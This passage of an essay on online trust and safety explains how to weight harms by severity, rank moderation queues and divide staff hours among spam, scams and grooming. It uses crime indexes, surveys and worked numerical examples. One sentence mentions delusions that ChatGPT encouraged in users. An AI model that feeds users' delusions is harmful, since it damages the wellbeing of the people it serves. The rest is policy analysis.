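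Weighting adds less information when the mix of offences stays the same. ONS found that its severity score and the ordinary crime rate had followed similar paths across England and Wales since 2003, and concluded that the score was more useful for individual police forces. In Suffolk, the crime rate fell by 17% between 2003 and 2016 while the severity score rose by 12%. Some of that rise probably occurred because police had recently become better at recording violent and sexual offences, which have high weights.

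The Sentencing Academy's *Technical Appendix Plotting Sentence Severity and Crime Seriousness* (2026) describes a newer scale meant to combine the two approaches. Its weights draw on guidelines, actual sentences and experts' opinions. Experts can fill gaps in the court data, but the weights then depend partly on who chose the experts.

### Asking people how bad online harms are

The sentences courts impose are little help with spam or clickbait, which courts rarely deal with. In *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021) instead interviewed 40 experts, most of whom worked on content policy, and 12 ordinary social media users. Each person sorted 20 cards by severity, each describing a different kind of content, and explained the order.

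From these explanations, Scheuerman and colleagues identified four types of harm (physical, emotional, relational and financial) and eight considerations that make a harm seem more or less severe, including how vulnerable the victim is, whether the victim had any choice, how many people suffer and how urgently someone needs to act. Nearly everyone put direct harm to children first. Most people considered harm to an individual child worse than coordinated attacks on many adults, so they weren't simply counting victims. Their rankings didn't depend on how common a harm was, and they didn't think that breaking the law made something worse in itself.

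Participants disagreed about whether abuse is worse in private or in public. One said victims of sextortion often don't know whom to turn to, while another said public harassment had driven her and people she knew out of online life. Personal experience affected the rankings. Only a former deputy sheriff put pornography at the top, and she did so because she associated it with violence. On average, ordinary users rated the promotion of self-injury and eating disorders as less severe than the industry experts did. Some people reasoned that viewers could choose whether to act on such content.

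The framework has no numbers, so a team could use it to decide what to ask about a case but not to add up harm. *Harmful YouTube Video Detection* (2024) criticises it for relying on what users perceive instead of observable features of the content. That reliance is a problem for engineers who want to train a classifier, but a post's features often don't show how severe the harm is, as when a man posts a nude photograph for revenge.

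In *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam about the severity of 66 types of harmful content. Each person saw a random half of the types, to keep the survey short. For each type, they said how much they would fine the person who posted it and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. They could enter any amount, because a five-point scale can't show that someone considers one thing 100 times as bad as another.

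When Americans rated how upsetting each type of harm was on a five-point scale, images of child exploitation scored 1.9 times as high as "engagement abuse", such as clickbait. Measured in money, they scored 15 times as high. In every country, severity grew roughly exponentially from the mildest type to the worst, doubling about every 24 places in the American ranking and every 46 in the Indian one.

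Even 15 is probably much too low, since it would make 16 clickbait posts worse than one image of child exploitation. The method of calculation may partly explain this. Jiang and colleagues capped the most extreme answers, then rescaled each person's figures so that the lowest became zero and the highest 550,000. If 97% of people gave clickbait their lowest figure and the other 3% gave it their highest, its average would be 16,500, close to the average of 17,453 from Americans. A few careless answers can therefore give a trivial harm a substantial weight, while no rating of a grave harm can count for more than 550,000.

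No two countries produced the same ranking. They mostly agreed about the worst and mildest content but not about the middle. Depictions of self-injury and content that sexualises minors each ranked 45 places higher in one country than in another. Marijuana sales ranked low in Brazil and the United States but high in Vietnam and Indonesia. For 18 of the 66 types of content, the highest and lowest rankings were at least 33 places apart. Only about 100 people in each country rated each type, so small differences in rank mean little, but chance alone is unlikely to explain gaps that large.

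A company that uses one set of weights worldwide will therefore go against the priorities of many of its users. Following local opinion isn't obviously better. Jiang and colleagues warn that people may underrate harms they know little about, such as the sale of prescription drugs, and that popular views can be wrong.

### Are the weights measuring the right thing?

Every set of weights reflects somebody's values. Sherman and colleagues defend theirs on the grounds that Parliament set up the body that writes the sentencing guidelines. A company can't make that defence of weights its own staff invent, such as those in Anthropic's risk score for hackers. But leaving the weights out is also a value judgement, because a plain count treats a homicide and a stolen chocolate bar as equally bad, which hardly anyone would defend.

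Courts also consider things that make no difference to the victim. In Ashby's list, causing death by dangerous driving has a Cambridge weight of 1,095 and causing death by careless driving has a weight of 3, although someone dies in both cases. The gap reflects how much the driver is to blame, even though Sherman and colleagues wanted to measure harm independently of blame. The ONS weights differ less, at 1,092 and 112.

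This would be a serious flaw in an index for AI companies. The delusions that ChatGPT encouraged, for example, could get a weight close to zero no matter how much the users suffered, because courts may have nobody to punish. Some criminologists have proposed using victims' own ratings from crime surveys, which would help. Sherman and colleagues object that such surveys miss rare, grave crimes such as homicide. A safety team could use victims' ratings for common harms and ask experts to rate harms whose victims can't answer.

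A single grave case can also dominate the total. A town with 1,000 shop thefts has 2,000 days of harm on the Cambridge weights. One homicide raises that to 7,475, though the town may be no more dangerous than the year before. Sherman and colleagues suggest averaging over five years. If a company expects four of its gravest cases a year, chance will typically move the annual number up or down by about two, or 50%. Over five years it expects 20, and the typical variation is about 4.5, or 22%. The average varies less from year to year but takes longer to show a real change, so the company should also report its gravest cases separately.

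Catastrophes that have never happened are harder to weight, because there are no past cases to go on. Courts in England and Wales sentenced nobody for treason between 2011 and 2015, so ONS gave it the same weight as violent disorder. The Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing similarly borrows weights from "near" offences for crimes under Britain's Online Safety Act that have no sentencing guidelines yet. Borrowing may work for a new kind of threatening message, but no ordinary crime resembles an epidemic that someone starts with an AI model's help. Even with a perfect weight, such an epidemic would add nothing to a total calculated by multiplying weights by past cases, because there have been none.

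For an event such as an engineered epidemic, a team has to estimate both likelihood and severity, which TSPA describes as the usual way to assess risk in trust and safety. Adding the harm from an epidemic to the harm from spam and scams would make the total as uncertain as the guess about the epidemic's likelihood, so it makes more sense to assess such risks separately.

People can manipulate weighted totals too. Recording a rape as a sexual assault, which has a weight of 365, would take 1,460 days off a police force's Cambridge total, as much as preventing 730 thefts from shops. Sherman and colleagues accept that their index could encourage this, but reply that grave offences are few enough to audit cheaply. Users can also distort severity ratings online. The Anti-Defamation League's design guide, *Hate Severity Report Option*, considers letting people indicate how severe a hateful post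 is when they report it. It warns that hateful groups could flood the most urgent option with false reports, and suggests wording the options so that it is hard to tell which has priority. That could also make it harder for a frightened victim to choose the right one.

### Which conclusions survive a change of weights?

Some conclusions hold under any reasonable set of weights. A team can find them by ranking the harms under several sets and trusting only the comparisons for which every set gives the same result. The table shows these rankings for six offences, using Ashby's weights and counts for England and Wales in 2015–16.

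| Offence | Number | Cambridge weight | ONS weight | Cambridge total | ONS total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault with injury | 402,316 | 19 | 184 | 7.6 million | 74.0 million |
| Harassment | 155,444 | 10 | 39 | 1.6 million | 6.1 million |
| Causing public fear, alarm or distress | 134,682 | 5 | 10 | 0.7 million | 1.3 million |
| Assault with intent to cause serious harm | 23,029 | 1,460 | 1,965 | 33.6 million | 45.3 million |
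| Threats to kill | 17,286 | 10 | 280 | 0.2 million | 4.8 million |
| Homicide | 574 | 5,475 | 7,979 | 3.1 million | 4.6 million |

The two indexes rank 11 of the 15 possible pairs of the six offences in the same order. Both put the two kinds of assault far above everything else, and both put homicide above public alarm, although there were over 200 times as many cases of public alarm. But they differ on which kind of assault does more total harm, so a police chief shouldn't base a decision on that comparison. Homicide also drops below harassment and threats to kill on the ONS weights.

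Agreement between these two indexes is weaker evidence than it looks, because both depend on how courts punish people. A safety team should include at least one set of weights from another source, such as victims' ratings. It should choose all the sets before seeing the results. Otherwise, someone who dislikes a conclusion can keep adding weights until the conclusion no longer holds.

Another approach is to work out how large a weight would have to be to change the answer. Suppose that in one year a platform's users see 100 million spam posts and adults groom 2,500 children. Grooming does more harm in total if one case is worse than

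100,000,000 / 2,500 = 40,000 spam posts

The American survey gave child exploitation images a weight of 15 relative to clickbait. Giving grooming the same weight relative to spam would put spam far ahead. But 16 spam posts would then count as worse than the grooming of a child, which is a good reason to reject that weight. If the team's other weights run from 100,000 to 1 million, grooming comes out ahead under all of them.

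The number of victims is uncertain too. If it could be from 500 to 10,000, the break-even weight could be from 200,000 down to 10,000. Grooming would then not always rank first, because 500 cases with a weight of 100,000 add up to only half the harm of the spam. The team would learn more from a better estimate of how many children are being groomed than from further debate about how severe grooming is.

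## How should a team divide its effort?

A team can use severity weights to decide which case a moderator opens next and how many people work on each kind of harm. The weights can't help with abuse that nobody has flagged, so the team also has to set aside time to look for it.

### Four items in a queue

A moderator should first open the item that does the most expected harm for each minute it waits. If p is the chance that the item breaks a rule, s is the harm from one view and v is the number of views it gets per minute, the expected harm per minute is

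p × s × v

Suppose four items arrive in the order shown in the table, and each takes a minute to review. The figures are invented.

| Item | Chance of violation | Harm per view | Views per minute | Expected harm per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam comment | 0.9 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Insult | 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Violent video | 0.3 | 10 | 100 | 300 |
| Threat to a named person | 0.6 | 200 | 1 | 120 |

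If the moderator takes them in order of arrival, the spam does harm for one minute, the insult for two, the video for three and the threat for four. The total is

9 × 1 + 10 × 2 + 300 × 3 + 120 × 4 = 1,409

If she starts with the video and the threat, the total harm falls by 57%, to 606, for the same four minutes of work.

Ranking the items only by how likely they are to break a rule would put the spam first and the video last, and the total would rise to 1,479. Yet the moderator would catch violations slightly sooner on average, after 2.1 minutes instead of 2.3. LinkedIn has ranked its queue by likelihood, according to *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025). LinkedIn said its ranking reduced the average time taken to catch violations, Social Media Today reports. The average could have fallen even if the most severe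 cases waited longer.

When some reviews take longer than others, the team should divide each score by the number of minutes the review takes. If the threat took five minutes to check, its score would drop from 120 to 24, still well above the insult's.

Facebook used to review reports in chronological order. In *How We Review Content*, King and Gotimer (2020) announced that software would instead rank user reports and its own detections by virality, severity and likelihood of violation. Meta has since written that its reviewers had often spent too much time on "low-severity or clearly non-violating content" and too little on the most severe violations. This is a rare admission that reviewers' effort, and not just the number of removals, had gone to the wrong cases. However, it appears on a page that promotes the newer system, and Meta doesn't say how many hours were involved.

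Volunteer moderators also differ in whether they put severe cases first. In *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), a study of Reddit moderators, some respondents did, while others worked straight through the queue. One said all that mattered was reviewing every report. Working straight through is reasonable if the moderator can clear the queue the same day, but not if it never empties.

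### When nobody else will see it

The formula fails for a groomer's message that the child has already read. It will get no more views, so its score is zero. Meta's answer, which Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues (2022), in *Bandits for Online Calibration*, describe, is to score an item as

(predicted future views + constant) × severity

The constant gives severe items a high score even when hardly anyone will see them. With a constant of 100, a message with severity 500 and no future views scores 50,000. A post with severity 1 would need 49,900 future views to match it. An AI company needs something similar because a conversation with a chatbot usually has no audience.

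Review is also less useful when the reviewer can no longer change the outcome. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026), which is about people checking AI-generated answers, therefore includes how much a reviewer can still change, alongside severity, likelihood of error and the cost of review. By the same reasoning, a message from a man the police have already arrested should rank below a similar message from one who is still free, unless it could help identify a victim.

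Meta first gave each type of violation a fixed amount of reviewer time, then moved to a single model that ranked everything. In August 2021, Avadhanula and colleagues tested a new way of estimating severity, which combined many specialised models and continually adjusted the weight given to each using reviewers' latest decisions. In a comparison covering about 2 million reviews, the new system raised the total score of the reviewed items by 13% over the single model with the same number of reviewers. The single model would have needed about 780,000 more reviewer hours a year, or roughly 430 full-time jobs, to match that.

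The true gain could be anywhere from 0.9% to 25.2%. It is measured in Meta's own score, which depends on the company's severity figures and view forecasts, so it doesn't show that users suffered 13% less harm. A manager who wanted her team's cases reviewed first could raise the score by arguing for a higher severity figure. Offenders can also exploit the ranking, because a thousand posts with 50 views each will all rank below a single post with 50,000 unless the software groups posts by account.

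It can also help to delay a review. In an example from Gocmen and colleagues, a text post does 2 units of harm a day for five days. A new video does 3 units on its first day, and is then equally likely to do no more harm or to do 6 units a day for four more days. The video scores higher on both current harm (3 against 2) and expected total harm (15 against 10). But a moderator who reviews the text first can check the next day whether the video is still spreading, and so avoid reviewing the half of such videos that aren't.

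Gocmen and colleagues, some of whom work at Meta, turned this idea into a ranking rule and simulated it on the real viewing histories of about 14,000 YouTube videos. The rule needed 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours than the two best existing rules in the comparison to prevent the same number of views of violating videos. However, they generated each video's chance of violating policy at random. They also did not weight views by severity, even though it makes sense to wait a day before reviewing a misleading advert but not a threat to a child.

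### Ranking needs people behind it

A company can have the tools to rank cases by harm and still not do it. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Hateful tweets were no more likely to have disappeared if they called for or described violence, or if they had more likes and replies. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely.

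The sample contained few violent tweets, so the study could have missed a modest preference for removing them. The figures also predate Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. But they fit poorly with a queue that puts severe and widely seen posts first.

Tonneau and colleagues then simulated such a queue. The best available classifiers were too inaccurate to remove hateful tweets automatically, but when they ranked all tweets, about half of the hateful ones were in the top 3.2%. Even with this ranking, the moderators Twitter reported having would have prevented only 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, on average across six languages. Paying for enough moderator hours to prevent 80% of it in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue.

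The action a moderator takes on an item also matters. Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues (2026), in *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation*, simulated a platform with 10,000 users and compared several ways of choosing between warnings, demotions, removals and bans. They scored each method by how far the platform ended up from targets for harmful content, user activity and engagement, and raised the score when punishments didn't fit the offence, so lower scores are better.

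| Method | Actions taken | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No moderation | 0 | 0.621 |
| Remove every post above a fixed level of harm | 40,882 | 0.677 |
| Match the penalty to the severity of the post | 46,819 | 0.315 |
| Controller that responds to past and current errors | 55,516 | 0.065 |
| Controller that predicts the effects of each action | 71,566 | 0.080 |

The controllers become stricter or more lenient as the platform moves away from its targets. The best method took about 16,000 fewer actions than the second best, so the results did not depend on the number of actions alone. The fixed rule met the target for harmful content but removed so much activity that it scored worse than doing nothing.

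That last result depends heavily on what Tessa and colleagues chose to measure. They weighted keeping users active and reducing harm equally, so someone who cared mainly about victims would rank the methods differently. They also assumed that the effects of a warning or removal never fade, and gave the controllers accurate information about the average effects. The simulation put no limit on staff time, so it can't show how to divide a fixed number of hours.

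### The last hour on each harm

Ranking works within a queue, but somebody still has to decide how many people work on spam and how many on grooming. Let A(x) be the harm that x hours on grooming avert, and B(y) the harm that y hours on spam avert. If the total number of hours is fixed, the team averts the most harm when

A′(x) = B′(y)

The last hour spent on spam should avert as much harm as the last hour spent on grooming. If the last hour on grooming averts more, the manager should move hours from spam to grooming until the two are equal.

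The table gives invented figures for a team with 500 hours to divide between three kinds of harm.

| Hours | Harm averted: grooming | Harm averted: scams | Harm averted: spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Next 100 | 250 | 180 | 60 |
| Next 100 | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| Next 100 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Next 100 | 30 | 30 | 5 |

Grooming is the most severe of the three harms, and the first hours spent on it avert the most. But the returns diminish because investigators follow the most promising leads first. If the team spent all 500 hours on grooming, the last 100 would go to weak leads instead of a basic spam filter, and the team would avert 960 units of harm. It does best with 200 hours on grooming, 200 on scams and 100 on spam, which avert 1,430 units.

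The manager doesn't need exact figures. If she gave grooming 300 hours and scams 100, the team would still avert 1,370 units, 4% less than the best division. Large mistakes, such as giving a grave harm no hours, are the ones to worry about.

The first hours spent on a problem sometimes achieve very little. A new investigations team may need software, legal advice and people who speak the right languages before it can finish a case. If 100 hours avert no harm and 400 avert 2,000 units of harm, a manager who tests the team with 100 hours will wrongly conclude that it is useless. She should compare the harm a fully working team would avert with the harm the same people would avert doing other work.

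A different method, published by Meta in *Robust and fair work allocation* (Allouah, Kroer and colleagues, 2022), first gives each category of harm enough reviewer hours for its forecast workload, then shares the spare hours fairly. Suppose a company has 500 hours, expects spam to need 300 and grooming 100, and all its reviewers can do either job equally well. If the categories have equal priority, each gets 50 of the 100 spare hours. This gives every category some protection if its forecast is too low, and no team sees all the spare hours go to another.

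Dividing hours by forecast workload doesn't account for how much harm the work will avert. A kind of abuse that software rarely flags has a small forecast workload, so it gets few hours at first. Splitting the spare hours equally helps a little, but the manager would avert more harm by giving them to whichever category benefits most from an extra hour.

If a team ranks categories strictly, reviewers may never reach the lower ones. In *QUEST*, Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021) simulated Facebook's queues to compare strict ranking with a 60:40 split of reviewers' time. Strict ranking did better when reviewers were scarce, since they spent nearly all their time on the top group. With more reviewers, the split did better because it let them reach valuable cases in a group that strict ranking had put last.

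A company could estimate what the last hours spent on each harm achieve by moving a few people between harms in randomly chosen countries and comparing the results with those in other countries. This costs little and helps check the claims of team leaders, who have good reason to exaggerate what they would do with more staff. Meta ran its 2021 test by language and region, so such experiments are practical. But Makhijani and colleagues warn that reviewers often work on several queues, so a change to one can affect the others.

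### Looking where nothing is flagged

No ranking can help with abuse that never enters the queue. The simplest way to find it is to check a random sample of everything on the service, as Pinterest does every day. Dobi and colleagues report that labelling the sample with a language model is about 15 times as fast as using people alone, at less than a tenth of the cost. They also found that prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. A team that relied on reports would therefore have a poor idea of how common each violation was.

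A team that wants good results can still influence an audit. Pinterest rechecks suspicious increases in prevalence before accepting them, which is statistically sound because false alarms tend to inflate the estimate for a rare violation. But if a team's bonus depended on low prevalence and it rechecked only the increases, it would correct only the errors that made it look bad. It should recheck some of the decreases too. Random audits are also of little use for very rare harms, as the sampling arithmetic showed.

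Reviewers can learn more per item from content that a classifier is unsure about. If the classifier gives a post a 99% chance of breaking a rule, a human decision will seldom add much information. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) suggests sending reviewers a mixture of uncertain items and items that look harmful. The mixture matters because time spent on uncertain but trivial posts leaves worse ones up for longer.

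Meta's ranking system does this by adding a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose a well-tested model gives one post a severity of 3, with a margin of 0.2, and a new model gives another post a severity of 2, with a margin of 2. The system adds each margin to the severity and ranks the second post higher, at 4 against 3.2. As reviewers label more posts from the new model, its margin shrinks, and its posts rank high only if their estimated severity is high. This helped Meta respond quickly to new abuse, such as the emojis that people used to insult black footballers after the 2021 European Championship final.

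However, a classifier can be highly confident in a wrong answer. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of language models as moderators, found that human review helps more when a model's confidence better predicts its mistakes. If a classifier gives a groomer's friendly message a 99% chance of being harmless, the message will never count as uncertain. Meta's bonus also requires at least one model to have flagged the post.

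Surveys can find those cases because they don't depend on software. Instagram's 2021 survey uncovered unwanted sexual advances that few teenagers had reported. If 1 in 100 young users has had a particular bad experience, a survey of 10,000 will find about 100 of them, give or take 20, and it is cheap compared with labelling millions of messages. Some respondents will misunderstand the question or make things up, so the trend is more reliable than any single result. A company could also make the trend look better by changing the wording. The best protection is to fix the questions in advance and have an outside body ask them.

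### What is a failed search worth?

A team should also keep some investigators free to follow hunches, even though most hunches lead nowhere. A researcher and a reporter found the network of paedophiles on Instagram within minutes of starting to look.

A search that finds nothing is valuable if it changes what the team does next. Suppose a platform has added voice chat, and its staff think there is a 40% chance that groomers are using it. A dedicated unit would avert 1,000 units of harm if they are and none if they aren't, while the same people could avert 300 units elsewhere. If the team sets up the unit immediately, its average gain is

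0.4 × 1,000 − 300 = 100

Now suppose an investigator searches first. This takes time in which she could have averted 40 units of harm, and she has an 80% chance of finding the groomers if they are there. The chance that she finds them is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%, and the team then sets up the unit and gains 700. If she finds nothing, the chance that groomers are using voice chat falls to

(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6) ≈ 12%

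The unit would then avert about 120 units on average, less than the 300 its staff could avert elsewhere, so the team doesn't set it up. The average gain from searching first is

0.32 × 700 − 40 = 184

This is 84 more than without the search, even though 68% of such searches find nothing. The whole benefit comes from those failed searches, because a successful one only confirms a plan the team would have followed anyway.

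A careless search is much less useful. If the investigator had only a 10% chance of finding the groomers, failing to find them would lower the probability that they are there from 40% to 37.5%. The team should then still set up the unit, so the search would have used 40 units without changing the decision. When she finds no abuse, she should therefore also record where she looked and how likely she was to find it if it was there.

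Colleagues can test how well an investigator finds groomers by planting fake accounts. If they create 20 accounts that behave like groomers and she finds 16, her success rate is about 80%. Real groomers may hide better, so the true rate is probably lower. The test also makes it harder for her to do nothing in her unassigned hours and report that all is well. She could still cheat by learning to spot the fakes, so somebody outside her unit should design them and change them often.

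As with its other work, the team should add hours to the search for unknown abuse until another hour would be worth no more than an hour of ordinary work. Since nobody can estimate that accurately, a sensible manager would set aside a modest, fixed share of the team's time for a year or more, so that she isn't tempted to cut it after every month without a discovery.

### Rewarding good cases

Even if investigators get a flat salary, as the multitask model suggests, someone still needs to assess their work. The obvious way is for a senior colleague to reread a random sample of their cases. If a case takes 40 hours to investigate and 4 to reread, rereading one in ten adds only 1% to the total time spent on cases.

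Platforms already check ordinary moderation in this way. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes how highly trained specialists label a reference set of content so that the company can compare its much larger workforce's decisions with theirs. This measures whether moderators apply the rules correctly. Investigators also choose what to pursue, so the Pinterest example is weaker evidence that the method would work for them.

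That choice is the easiest thing to manipulate. TSPA says companies often want a high action rate, meaning that a large share of reviews lead to a removal or another measure. An investigator judged on her action rate would avoid doubtful leads, and one judged on the quality of her finished cases would pick simple ones. The senior colleague should therefore also read some of the leads the investigator rejected and some of the cases she closed without acting. TSPA adds that when someone is in imminent physical danger, it may be worth accepting several wrongful actions to avoid one missed case, so the assessment shouldn't treat all errors alike.

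Executives' staffing decisions need similar scrutiny. If a company published the hours it spends on each kind of harm, outsiders could see whether its staffing matched its stated priorities. Moderators' hours would be easy to report because, as TSPA notes, review time comes from event logs and takes no extra reviewing. Engineers could estimate how they divide their weeks, which would be less accurate but good enough to show whether they spend 1% or 20% of their time combating grooming.

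Published hours would also be easy to distort. A company could record every nudity case that might involve a teenager as child protection, or assign more people to grave harms without giving them useful work. Automatic time records can also mislead. Makhijani and colleagues mention that Facebook could detect inactivity partly from a lack of mouse and keyboard use, so an investigator reading a long conversation might seem idle. Hours should appear alongside survey results or case reviews, so that a company can't take credit just for the time it spent.

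### What the law already requires

European regulators could ask for much of this under existing law. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess the severity and probability of their services' risks every year, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. Independent auditors check their compliance. But Davy found that the published assessments and audits rarely include measures of whether the companies' safety work succeeds.

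Britain's Online Safety Act also requires services to assess the risks from illegal content and, where relevant, the risks to children, and then to have proportionate systems for dealing with those risks. Shortly before the law passed, Ofcom said it included strong powers to gather information and enforce the rules. The maximum fine is 10% of global turnover.

These duties make a company consider severity, but they don't make it assign staff time according to risk. A regulator could partly address this by asking, for each harm that a company rates as severe, how many people work on it and what the company expects ten more people to achieve. The obvious way to cheat would be to rate the harm as less severe, so it would help if the regulator surveyed users itself and compared the results with the company's assessment.

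Fines only deter companies that expect to pay them. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that preventing 80% of engagement with hateful German tweets would have cost Twitter about $21 million a year, less than half the maximum fine of €50 million under the German law then in force. They add that enforcement of such laws has lagged, which leaves a company little financial reason to spend that money.
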